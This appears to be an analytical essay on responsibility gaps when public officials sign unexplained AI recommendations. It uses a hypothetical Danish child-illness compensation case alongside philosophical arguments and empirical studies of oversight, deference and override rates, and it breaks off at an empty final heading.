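# Responsibility gaps in black-box decision systems used with human oversight

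## Black-box recommendations, official discretion and the responsibility gap

Public authorities in many countries use software to help decide individual cases, such as who gets a benefit or which family a social worker should visit. Commonly, the software recommends an outcome and an official makes or signs the decision. Often the official can see the facts that went in and the recommendation that came out, but cannot understand how the software got from one to the other. Such a system is called a *black box*. When such a decision does harm, it may seem right to hold somebody responsible, yet be hard to find anybody who meets the conditions for responsibility. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. Authorities usually reply that the official who signed is responsible, and much of the dispute is about whether they are right.

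### Parent A

*What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt, 2021) uses a small Danish case in which Parent A stays at home to care for a sick child and asks the municipality to make up the lost earnings. The statute grants compensation if the child has a substantial and permanent impairment or a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". The child must also need care at home because of the condition, and a parent must be the most suitable person to give it. The municipality refuses on the ground that the child's illness is not serious under the statute.

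The rule has been in the Danish Child's Act since 2024, and the Danish wording is stricter than the English translation suggests. Gladsaxe Kommune, one of the municipalities that apply the rule, explains that the illness must be serious and also either chronic or long-term. The official guidance, Social- og Boligministeriet's *Vejledning om hjælp og støtte til børn og unge med funktionsnedsættelse* (2024), describes a serious illness as one with grave consequences for daily life. A chronic illness normally lasts several years, and a long-term one a year or more, though the guidance does not exclude help for a shorter illness. A diagnosis is neither necessary nor decisive, so the municipality has to assess the individual child instead of relying on a list of diseases.

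A decision by Ankestyrelsen, the national appeals board, illustrates that assessment. The mother of a premature baby had asked for compensation. Premature babies run a higher risk of serious complications from infections, and the board accepted that some months of care at home after maternity leave made sense. It still turned her down because nobody had found a serious chronic or long-term illness in her child. A parent who disagrees with such a refusal at least knows which finding to contest.

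In a hypothetical version of Parent A's case, the municipality has bought a system that a supplier trained on several thousand earlier decisions. The system processes Parent A's file and returns "refuse", with no grounds. The caseworker reads the file, sees nothing that plainly contradicts the recommendation, writes that the illness is not serious, and signs the decision.

The system is fictional, but Danish practice is moving towards similar ones. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, tells its members that in employment casework they may use AI to recommend measures for a citizen, but may not make decisions by automated processing alone, and that a human caseworker must always be involved. In September 2026 the Danish digitisation agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, sent out for consultation a draft bill on the use of AI on personal data across the public sector, *Forslag til lov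 om offentlige myndigheders og organers udvikling og anvendelse* (2026). Küçüksu and Olsen report that an earlier draft, from February 2026, lapsed when an election intervened. According to Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026), the coming law could bring social workers more recommendations about the next step in a case. Computerworld's *Ekspert* (2026) had earlier reported criticism that the draft does not make clear enough how the human is to keep control.

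Olsen and his co-authors describe the underlying worry as follows. Somebody must be responsible for a discretionary decision and able to give reasons for it, but with a black box there may be no such person. This may be so even when a human is in the loop, because she defers to the machine so far that her approval is a rubber stamp. They call the result a "vacancy of accountability". They do not think it calls for new law, since in their view the existing legal duty to give reasons protects citizens well enough, however the machine works internally.

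### What discretion adds

The worry concerns discretionary decisions in particular. If a statute paid a fixed sum for every child under two, anyone could check a decision against the child's date of birth, and it would matter less who or what had made it. Discretionary decisions cannot be checked so easily. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, start from the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis's definition of discretion as a public officer's freedom, within the limits of her authority, "to make a choice among possible courses of action and inaction". They add Michael Lipsky's observation that front-line officials need discretion because the rules they apply are often ambiguous or contradictory.

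In Parent A's case, an official has to judge whether the illness affects the child's life enough to count as serious. This choice is easy to overlook because the statute, which Gentofte Kommune reprints for applicants, requires the municipality to pay when the conditions hold. Some lawyers would call the judgement interpretation and keep "discretion" for an open choice between outcomes. The wider sense of "discretion", which covers both, is more useful for questions of responsibility, because in both cases the official has to weigh considerations whose weight the law does not settle.

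Goldsmith and Yang describe a trade-off in which officials who fit decisions more closely to individual circumstances make them less uniform and harder for auditors to check against a standard. Discretion is still compatible with accountability, since officials with wide discretion have to justify what they do. In European administrative law, Olsen and his co-authors note, wider discretion even calls for a more thorough explanation. Black-box recommendations are therefore most awkward where officials have the most discretion.

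### Which systems are opaque, and to whom

A system can be opaque for three reasons. It may be too complex for anyone to follow. The authority may keep the system's workings secret, for instance to stop people gaming a fraud check. Or the supplier may withhold them as a trade secret. These can look the same to a caseworker, but the remedies differ. An authority can publish what it has kept secret, and it can write a right of inspection into its contract with the supplier, but neither step makes a very complex model understandable.

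People also cannot tell from the label "AI" whether a system is opaque. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides systems called AI into five types, based on technical differences that change what officials, citizens or auditors can do.

| Type | Where its behaviour comes from | Example | Effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
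| Hand-coded | People write the rules | Benefit eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California | Steps are traceable, but discretion moves from the official into the software |
| Glass-box | It learns rules from data, and experts can inspect them | Allegheny County's family screening tool, which scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 | Auditors can see what drives a score; responsibility blurs between model, data, designer and user |
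| Black-box | It learns from data in a form that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect | Amazon's abandoned résumé screener | The authority struggles to justify a decision, and the citizen to contest it |
| General-purpose | A provider, usually external, trains it broadly; others adapt it to a task | New York City's MyCity chatbot | Developer, platform provider and authority each control only a part |
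| Agentic | Usually a general-purpose model that pursues goals over many steps | Estonia's Bürokratt, still in development | Outcomes are harder to trace to one decision or one person |

These systems differ in how they failed as well as in how they were designed. The American benefit platforms typically went wrong because somebody had coded a rule incorrectly, and an investigator can find such a rule and ask who wrote it. Amazon's screener learned from ten years of résumés to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, and no single rule in it contained the bias. MyCity wrongly advised employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city had used it to answer legal questions without testing it enough for that purpose.

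General-purpose systems raise another problem because they can produce explanations. If the invented system were a large language model, it could add a fluent paragraph on why the illness of Parent A's child is not serious. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that such text is not guaranteed to reflect the actual basis of the output, so the caseworker might be no better informed after reading it.

Their typology is based on what experts can inspect, which is the right test for an audit, but responsibility for a single decision depends on what the official can understand. A caseworker who saw only a score of 17 would be working with a black box in practice, even if every coefficient in the model were public. According to the typology, a regression with thousands of variables can also defeat human understanding, and so can thousands of interacting hand-written rules. If experts cannot follow a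 system, the caseworker cannot either.

The typology also shows how widely research findings apply. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 much-cited papers on AI in government and found that most did not specify the system they studied well enough, and that many drew broader conclusions than that system could support. Findings about officials who use a rule-based calculator may have little relevance to officials who receive unexplained scores.

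### Deciding and supervising

Opacity creates a responsibility gap only when work is divided between the system and people in a certain way. Under full automation, the system's output becomes the decision and nobody looks at the case. At the other extreme, an official decides every case herself and treats the recommendation as one input among several. Supervision falls between these extremes. The system in effect decides, while a person watches it run, checks samples or steps in when something looks wrong. In the American benefit platforms, for example, caseworkers often reviewed a sample of outputs before the results became final.

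Olsen and his co-authors observe that most systems in public administration are in practice hybrids of human and machine work. "Human in the loop" can describe nearly all of them, so the phrase does little to distinguish between them. Officially, Parent A's caseworker decides. But if she signs forty recommendations in an afternoon and looks closely only at the odd ones, her role is much closer to supervision.

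### Kinds of responsibility

Whether anyone is responsible for the refusal depends on what "responsible" means. Anything that helped cause the refusal is causally responsible for it, including the system and the past decisions it learned from, just as a storm can be responsible for a flood. Moral responsibility belongs to persons. It concerns whether someone deserves praise or blame for what she did, which depends on what she knew and what she could have done instead. Legal responsibility is whatever the law assigns, and the law can assign it to an organisation or to someone who did nothing wrong.

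The municipality issued the refusal to Parent A and, as Olsen and his co-authors stress, remains fully responsible for it in law, however the decision came about. Parent A therefore knows whom to appeal against. Any responsibility gap here must lie within the municipality, where there may be no person who properly answers for the decision.

Standing behind a decision can mean two things. *Accountability*, in one sense, means being a fitting target of blame or sanction. *Answerability* means being the person whom others can properly ask for the reasons, and it implies no fault. Writers on public administration often combine the two. Goldsmith and Yang report the standard definition of accountability, which goes back to Mark Bovens, as an agent's obligation to explain and justify its conduct to somebody with the power to question and judge it. But suppose the refusal was correct and the child's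 illness really is mild. Nobody deserves blame, yet Parent A may still ask for the reasons, and somebody ought to be able to give them. If the only true reply is that the system recommended the refusal, answerability has failed even though the decision was correct.

### Matthias's argument, and the human who was meant to answer it

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins from nearly the same two senses of responsibility. In the first, a responsible person can explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. In the second, she is a fitting object of attitudes such as resentment and praise. Matthias argues that responsibility requires control, so it is just to hold someone responsible only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives in light of them.

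Matthias argues that this condition causes little trouble with ordinary machines. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and accepts responsibility. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible for the flaw. This division of responsibility fails for learning machines. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. Some systems also keep learning in use by trial and error, so mistakes are part of how they work. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and makes him miss a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters to suit the building's traffic. Nobody had enough control, so blaming anybody would be unjust. Society must then either give up such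 machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

Only the opacity carries over to Parent A. The supplier cannot predict how the model will treat every file, and the caseworker cannot inspect how it treated this one. Olsen and his co-authors point out that an authority can stop a system's learning after the initial training, and a model frozen in this way will not drift as the lift did.

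Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, and in a footnote he mentions the "trivial solution" that a human expert should verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the program was meant for places without an expert, and adds that nobody would need the machines if each could have an expert to control it. More generally, he holds that supervision fails when the machine has better information than its operator or works too fast for her, and that it can also cost too much.

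Public administration looks well suited to the trivial solution of putting a human in the loop, since the caseworker is already employed, knows the field, and can take days over a file if necessary. Her review seemed to close the gap because the decision again had an author who could have chosen otherwise. Matthias's objection about cost has some force, since a caseworker who redoes the whole assessment saves the municipality little time. But he overstates it, because an authority might want a second opinion for the sake of consistency even if it saves nothing. The harder difficulty is that his condition for control requires the caseworker to know the facts that bear on her choice, as well as to be free to reject the recommendation. If the system tells her only "refuse", she may not have those facts.

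## What an official must know to be responsible for a decision

Matthias holds that a responsible person must know the particular facts surrounding her action. That leaves open how much an official must know about a system whose recommendation she signs. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) answer this in detail in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They think a human should usually make the final decision, because the people who built or bought a system often could not have foreseen a particular bad output. But they argue that this human can often be responsible, in the sense of accountable, only if she has an explanation of the recommendation.

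Baum and colleagues want someone to be responsible for the decision for two reasons. First, a person who may be blamed has an incentive to decide carefully. Second, a victim of discrimination should be able to demand that someone own up, apologise and make amends. If nobody is responsible, she is in the same moral position as the victim of a natural disaster, which seems wrong when people built, bought and used the system that harmed her. Baum and colleagues concede that an answerable person, who could at least explain the decision, might give her part of what justice requires.

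### Knowing what one is doing

In one example, Herbert, a personnel manager, has to fill an important post. A recommendation system advises him to exclude April, a Black woman, and he does. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert justifiably believes it is not, because it is accredited. He is therefore not to blame for his ignorance.

Whether Herbert is responsible for discriminating against April depends on what philosophers call the *epistemic condition*. In Baum and colleagues' version, a person is morally responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know it under the relevant descriptions. The idea that one action has many descriptions goes back to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Suppose a woman flips a switch, which turns on the light and, unforeseeably, electrocutes her neighbour. On this view, flipping the switch, turning on the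 light and electrocuting the neighbour are three descriptions of one action. She is not directly responsible for the action under the third description, because she could not have known that she was electrocuting anyone.

Herbert is in the same position. He knows that he is rejecting April's application, and he is responsible for that. He has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for discriminating.

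In the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, a plain-language version of the argument, Eva Schmidt, one of Herbert's inventors, writes that we cannot hold people responsible for decisions if they were "unaware of their potential moral implications". The original paper's condition, being "in a position to know", leaves an official with fewer excuses. If a glance at the file would have shown her what was wrong, she was in a position to know it and cannot excuse herself by saying that she never looked.

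Parent A's caseworker could be in Herbert's position even without any discrimination by race or sex. Suppose the municipality's hypothetical system has learned from old decisions to refuse compensation for almost every child without a diagnosis, although the Danish guidance does not require one. The caseworker who signs knows that she is refusing compensation, but not that she is applying a test contrary to the guidance, and she could not discover this from the file. If the system showed that the missing diagnosis had counted most, she could spot the mistake at once.

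Explanations help less when a bias works through proxies for a trait such as race. Herbert might learn that April's university, hobbies and postcode had counted against her, but this would alert him to the bias only if he knew, for example, that the university was historically Black. Baum and colleagues accept that explanations make the epistemic condition easier to meet but do not guarantee that anyone meets it.

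The argument so far covers the case where Herbert excludes April because the system recommended it. If he had read her application himself and found her plainly weaker than the others, he would have had his own grounds for excluding her, whatever had happened inside the system. The argument therefore seems not to apply to an official who assesses every case herself, which is the second case Baum and colleagues consider.

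### When the official and the system disagree

This time Herbert goes through the ten best applications before he looks at the system's shortlist. He puts April in his top three because she has more relevant experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. The system's top three does not include her. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so a contrary recommendation can reasonably make him doubt himself.

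Herbert may be right, and the system may have a bug or a bias. Or the system may have detected something he missed, such as that applicants with April's combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. He cannot tell which, and he cannot weigh the system's reasons against his own because he does not know them. Baum and colleagues conclude that his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her. Even if he wanted to harm the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know whether to hire April. Because he cannot steer his decision towards any goal, good or bad, he is not directly responsible for it in the relevant sense.

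Baum and colleagues argue that such disagreements matter even if they are rare. When Herbert and the system agree, or when his own reasons are conclusive anyway, the recommendation changes nothing and is pointless. When they disagree and his reasons are not conclusive, the recommendation could improve his decision, which is why the company bought the system, but without an explanation it also undermines his responsibility for that decision.

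An explanation would resolve Herbert's predicament by showing him what kind of disagreement he has with the system. Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements of fact, where the two sides represent the world differently, from disagreements of relation, where they accept the same facts but differ on what those facts count for. For example, Parent A's caseworker might think the illness is serious because the child has been in hospital four times this year, while the system still returns "refuse". The system may have registered only two of the stays, in which case she can correct the record. Or it may have registered all four but given them little weight, in which case it is for her to judge what "serious" means under the statute. She cannot tell from the word "refuse" which of these has happened.

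When an official and the system disagree, she can find out more before following either the system or her own judgment. A caseworker with days to spare, for example, can telephone the hospital. Even an unexplained disagreement helps her decide which files deserve the call. Her choice becomes arbitrary only once she has run out of time or of things to ask.

Baum and colleagues also set up the case so that either Herbert or the system is mistaken, but in a discretionary decision perhaps neither is. According to *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how people and AI agents work together, disagreement need not indicate an error, since people may legitimately rank values differently. If four hospital stays could reasonably count as serious or as not serious, a caseworker who sticks to her own view is exercising the discretion the law gave her rather than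 deciding arbitrarily. But she would need to know that the disagreement was of this kind, which again requires seeing the system's reasons.

### Relying on the track record

Herbert could also ask whether he or the system is usually right. If the system has the better record, he should follow it, and his choice is then not arbitrary. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a track record sometimes eases the problem, but reply that in many situations the two records are equally good or equally bad, and that a record can be hard to establish.

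The first reply is not very strong, since records will seldom be exactly equal. The second is much better, particularly for discretionary decisions. Nobody can say that a system is right about serious illness in nine cases out of ten without a list of right answers. The national appeals board could supply some, but it sees only the cases that parents bring, and parents do not appeal against generous decisions. The municipality could use its own past decisions, but it would then be measuring how well the system imitates earlier caseworkers, and their mistakes would count as correct answers.

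Still, to see how much would follow from the objection in its best case, suppose someone has measured both records against a standard everyone accepts. On a yes-or-no question, the system is right 90% of the time and the official 80%. Their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong on the files the system gets wrong than on the others. These invented numbers give the following results for 1,000 files.

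| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 720 | 180 |
| System wrong | 80 | 20 |

The official and the system disagree in 260 files, or 26%. The system is right in 180 of these, or 69%. If the official knows this and has nothing else to go on, she should follow the system every time. She will then be right in 900 files instead of the 800 she would get right alone. But the municipality would get the same 900 right without her, so she adds nothing to the accuracy of the decisions.

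The table also shows that agreement between the official and the system is more useful than Baum and colleagues acknowledge. When the two agree, they are right in 720 of 740 files, or 97%. Agreement does not change any decision, but it lets the official safely stop checking those files and spend more time on the other 260.

Suppose the system now gives its reasons, and these help her catch half of its 100 errors, while she wrongly overturns 2% of its 900 correct recommendations. She gains 50 correct decisions and loses 18, for a total of 932, or 93.2%. She corrects fewer errors than she would by trusting her own judgement throughout (50 against 80), but she also overturns far fewer correct recommendations (18 against 180). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight in this way, as a signal detection problem in which an overseer who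 catches errors also risks raising false alarms.

If a system makes 900 correct recommendations and 100 wrong ones, an official who catches half the errors does no better than the system alone if she also wrongly overturns 50 of the correct recommendations, or about 5.6%. In general, if the system is right with probability *a* and she catches a share *c* of its errors, she improves on it only if she wrongly overturns less than *c*(1 − *a*)/*a* of its correct recommendations. This limit falls as the system gets more accurate, which makes it easier for a conscientious official to do net harm. For a system that is right 99% of the time, and an official who still catches half its errors, the limit is about 0.5%.

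It is optimistic to assume that reasons would make the official so selective. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* reports that explanations do not consistently help people and AI do better together than either does alone, and that a fluent rationale may lead people to accept a recommendation without identifying its real basis. Establishing how officials behave in practice requires empirical evidence rather than invented numbers.

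The example also assumes that the official is equally unsure about every file. Suppose instead that in 250 of the 1,000 files the evidence is so clear that she is right 98% of the time, and that she can recognise these files. If she decides those herself and follows the system on the other 750, she gets 245 + 675 = 920 right, without needing any explanations. This assumes that the system is no more accurate on the clear files than on the rest. It may well be more accurate on them, in which case the advantage of dividing the files this way shrinks or disappears. But the example shows that an official can sometimes contribute by knowing when she is reliable, even if she has no idea how the system works.

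The second assumption is that the system's errors and the official's are independent. A system that learned from earlier caseworkers will probably make some of the same mistakes they did. If the official is also wrong on 50 of the system's 100 errors, instead of 20, the two disagree in only 200 files, and the system is right in 75% of them. She then has even more reason to defer, and her unaided judgement could correct at most 50 errors.

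### Whether deferring is a responsible choice

On the original numbers, an official who sees none of the system's reasons acts rationally by following it every time. Some writers think this means she ought to follow it. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the systems'. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor might in principle be liable for not using a high-performing device that would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis.

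Professionals also defer to one another all the time. As *When the Algorithm Speaks First* observes, a treating doctor relies on radiologists and pathologists whose reasoning she cannot fully inspect, and an expert who recognises a lesion at a glance may be unable to give her reasons. One difference is that the doctor can question the radiologist, who is accountable for the report. Parent A's caseworker can ask the supplier, but the supplier may not know why the model treated this file as it did.

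Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, consider a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will recur. He has evidence that the system is reliable, but he cannot check this particular prediction, systems do malfunction, and the stakes are high. They argue that even if the prediction is true, he does not know that it is, because his belief could easily have been false. If the same reasoning applies to the caseworker, a good track record can make it rational for her to sign the refusal without enabling her to know that it is right.

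That result comes close to ruling out responsibility even for officials who work without software. The official who decides alone is wrong in one file out of five, and in many of the others she does not know that she is right. If responsibility required knowing that the decision was correct, hardly any official who judged a difficult case would be responsible for it. It makes more sense to require that an official know what she is deciding, on what grounds, and at roughly what risk of error.

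By that standard, the deferring official knows that she is following a system that is wrong in one case out of ten. She is therefore responsible for taking that risk with a family's income, much as a doctor is responsible for prescribing a drug with known side effects. But her reason to trust the system does not concern this child, and she has not herself found that the child's illness is not serious. The decision she signs nevertheless states that finding, which Parent A will want to contest. Her deference may be a responsible policy and still leave nobody responsible for the judgement the statute requires.

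Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, makes a similar point about medicine. He accepts that it may sometimes be enough for a black box to have passed the safety and reliability tests required of drugs and devices, but not where doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. The view that a doctor may rely on any system that has passed such tests, which he calls the Validation View, is supported by the fact that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. In a case he borrows from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The doctor can tell her that the system is accurate, but not why it ranks this treatment above the others, and she needs to know why in order to choose.

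Holm adds that a prediction alone cannot determine what to do, because a treatment decision also needs premises about what matters to the patient. The difficulty is greater for Parent A, because a medical prediction leaves the value judgement to the doctor and the patient, whereas "refuse" already contains a judgement about how much suffering and disruption counts as serious. A caseworker who defers to it leaves both the factual assessment and the value judgement to the system.

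An official who defers to a system does not necessarily do wrong. Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014) suggests that someone who could work out a moral truth for herself only with great difficulty should perhaps almost always defer to others, because otherwise she is likely to act wrongly, though her deference may still fall short of the ideal. This seems to describe an overworked caseworker with a good system. Deference can also be less innocent. *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, examines algorithms in criminal sentencing and teacher evaluation, and describes people who distance themselves from morally suspect actions by "laundering" their agency through the algorithm. An official who does this signs the same form as the overworked caseworker, but the two differ in whether they had good grounds to trust the system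 and whether they would have wanted to know if it was wrong.

### The power to decide otherwise

Responsibility is usually taken to require control as well as knowledge. The *control condition* requires that what happens depend on the person in the right way. Baum and colleagues concentrate on knowledge but note that the two conditions are connected. On an influential account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, control includes the ability to act on the reasons that favour an action. An official who cannot see the system's reasons cannot act on them, so her ignorance also reduces her control.

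Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a group of computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists that includes Baum, bring both conditions into a definition of effective oversight. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk. A person oversees a system effectively, on their definition, if and only if she has:

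- causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk and what would avert it;
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on any available course of action and carry it through;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do what the role requires.

The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Fitting intentions are needed because a person can be fully responsible and still oversee badly. For example, a racist who reviews university admissions might have all the power and knowledge he needs, and use them to overrule the system whenever it ranks a Black applicant highly. All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of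 each is enough depends on the setting.

An official lacks causal power if her only options are what the group calls pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that nobody will consider. An unattractive option is still a real option. Parent A's caseworker has causal power if she can override the system, even if she would have to explain herself to an irritated manager, but not if the software changes her decision back overnight. Self-control can fail for ordinary reasons, such as work so monotonous that no normal person could concentrate on it, which might be true of the fortieth recommendation in an afternoon.

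Under this definition, an official who rationally defers every time lacks epistemic access, and her oversight is not effective. She may have the power to override, a clear head and the best intentions, but she cannot tell which of the 1,000 recommendations are the 100 wrong ones, so she prevents none of them. The EU's data protection supervisor applies a similar test, reserving the word "effective" for human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). An authority that gives its officials only the system's good track record therefore cannot expect them to be both rational and effective. It has to give them something more, such as reasons or time to investigate, or accept that the system is deciding.

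*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people notice when a choice is not a real one. In its experiment, 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each situation offered six actions, and a simulated AI greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject every action. In the last situation the drone crashed whatever they did, and the researchers then asked them how responsible they felt.

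Participants with a single selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more, and felt that they had known less and done less to cause it. Participants with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so it seems that people do not need many options to feel responsible, as long as they have a meaningful choice. All participants could formally reject every action, but they did so in under 2% of decisions. The researchers think this was probably because doing nothing could not have saved the drone, so Sterz and colleagues would call rejection a pseudo-option here.

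The participants were not trained overseers, nothing real was at stake, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. But the accuracy results closely fit the arithmetic above. In situations that had a correct action, the AI never greyed it out, and participants did better only when the AI greyed out every other action. In that task, at least, the design that produced the best decisions also left the human least responsible for them.

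Parent A's caseworker can formally choose either "refuse" or "grant", but whether she would feel free to grant against the system's advice depends partly on how the municipality organises her work. Sterz and colleagues expect that an official could become more attentive if she has a duty to explain herself. They also warn that this duty could have the opposite effect if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, since an official who doubts that she could justify an override may then decide not to make one.

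## How officials use recommendations: the evidence

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to search immigration records and recommend what a caseworker should consider doing next about a particular migrant. The caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, which the campaign group Privacy International wrote after a year of freedom of information requests, officials seem to have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

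The Home Office has described the tool more favourably to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records that the Home Office sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. An acceptance also has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. The ICO accepted this account, but it was deciding which documents the Home Office could withhold, so it did not have to judge how well caseworkers review recommendations.

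The two accounts are compatible, since a manual can encourage staff to reject bad recommendations while the software makes every rejection extra work. Privacy International took its description from Home Office documents and repeated it in a formal complaint, summarised in *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025). It therefore seems to be right that caseworkers have to explain only rejections. Finding out how far this rule changes what they do would require comparing acceptance rates with and without it.

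IPIC applies rules that people wrote. With a black box, the same requirement would probably discourage officials even more from rejecting recommendations. Parent A's caseworker would have to explain why she disagreed with "refuse" without knowing why the system recommended it.

### One override in a hundred

From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups using 24 data points. The group determined what help a person could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early statistics indicating that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. They rarely made changes mainly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG, a German research institute, adds that the rules themselves made it difficult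 to move a person to another group.

The figure covers only the system's early period, and practice varied between offices. In many, the computer's result was final. In others, clerks treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted decisions to what the unemployed person expected. Clerks could also influence the result without overriding it, because they entered the answers from an interview. For a question such as what mainly kept the person out of work, they had to choose one of 22 set options. A clerk who knew which option led to which group could steer the score and would still appear in the statistics as agreeing with the computer.

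### Agreement as protection

The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors suggests that an official may follow a recommendation because it protects her. The economist Albright tested something close to this using a natural experiment in American bail courts, where judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed the judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions of risk stayed the same, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

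*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before facing a competitive election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice after the vote. The rate at which defendants missed court or were rearrested hardly changed, so public scrutiny made judges more likely to follow the algorithm without noticeably improving their decisions.

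Overrides can also be scarce. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who places homeless households in emergency shelter by default and can move only a few of them to better transitional housing. She should use an override only if it would gain more now than she expects to gain by saving it for a later case. Suppose she has two decisions left and one override. In half of all cases an override would achieve nothing, and in the other half it would raise welfare by 10 points on average. The saved override is then worth 5 points, so she should let the default stand in a case where changing it would gain 4, even though she knows the default is the worse choice in that case.

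Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual assignment more often when places had recently opened up, on Mondays, and early in the financial year. The researchers had to infer the usual assignment rule from past decisions, and staffing or intake schedules could explain the calendar pattern. Still, the findings give reason to expect override rates to vary even when the quality of the recommendations stays the same.

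### Four minutes a case

A heavy caseload can lead officials to approve requests routinely, even without an algorithm. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the creditor wins because the debtor has not responded. Court attorneys have to check more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average about 55 pages, and they spend around four minutes on each file. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had law students recheck 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of cases, there were defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a claim brought too late. Inconsistencies in 10% should have reduced the amount, and other errors in 32% should have required the creditor to amend the claim before judgment.

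Half of the sample was 92 cases chosen because a creditor had requested judgment, regardless of how the court ruled. The court had granted all 92 requests, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

The students took an average of 14 minutes to apply the research team's guidelines to a case. At that speed, 30,000 cases a year would take about 7,000 hours, compared with 2,000 hours at four minutes each. An authority that adds a human check without adding the hours for it is likely to get four-minute checks. Parent A's caseworker, with forty recommendations in a four-hour afternoon, has six minutes for each family.

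### Automation bias

All the officials described so far had practical reasons to agree with the system. Another explanation is automation bias, people's tendency to follow a machine without adequate checking even when they could check properly. Psychologists studied this bias in aviation and medicine long before governments used machine learning. They distinguish errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, where she follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. They suggest that people show this bias because they either believe machines are superior or want to avoid demanding mental work. But after seeing an algorithm make a mistake, people often lose confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

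Evidence from public administration is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, with 605 participants in the first, 904 in the second and 1,345 civil servants in the third. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other information. Some were told it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm significantly more than the expert in any of the three experiments.

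The experiments suggest only that participants did not defer to algorithms more than to experts. They may have deferred too much to both, which a comparison between the two would not reveal. The experiments are also a few years old, and the researchers warned at the time that deference might grow as officials became used to AI.

Who is responsible for routine approval depends on why it happens. A caseworker who could check a recommendation but doesn't bother may be at fault herself, but if she has only six minutes and a manager who queries every override, somebody else chose those conditions. The Polish clerks' reasons for agreeing and the four-minute reviews in Los Angeles point more to working conditions than to carelessness.

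### Overriding good advice

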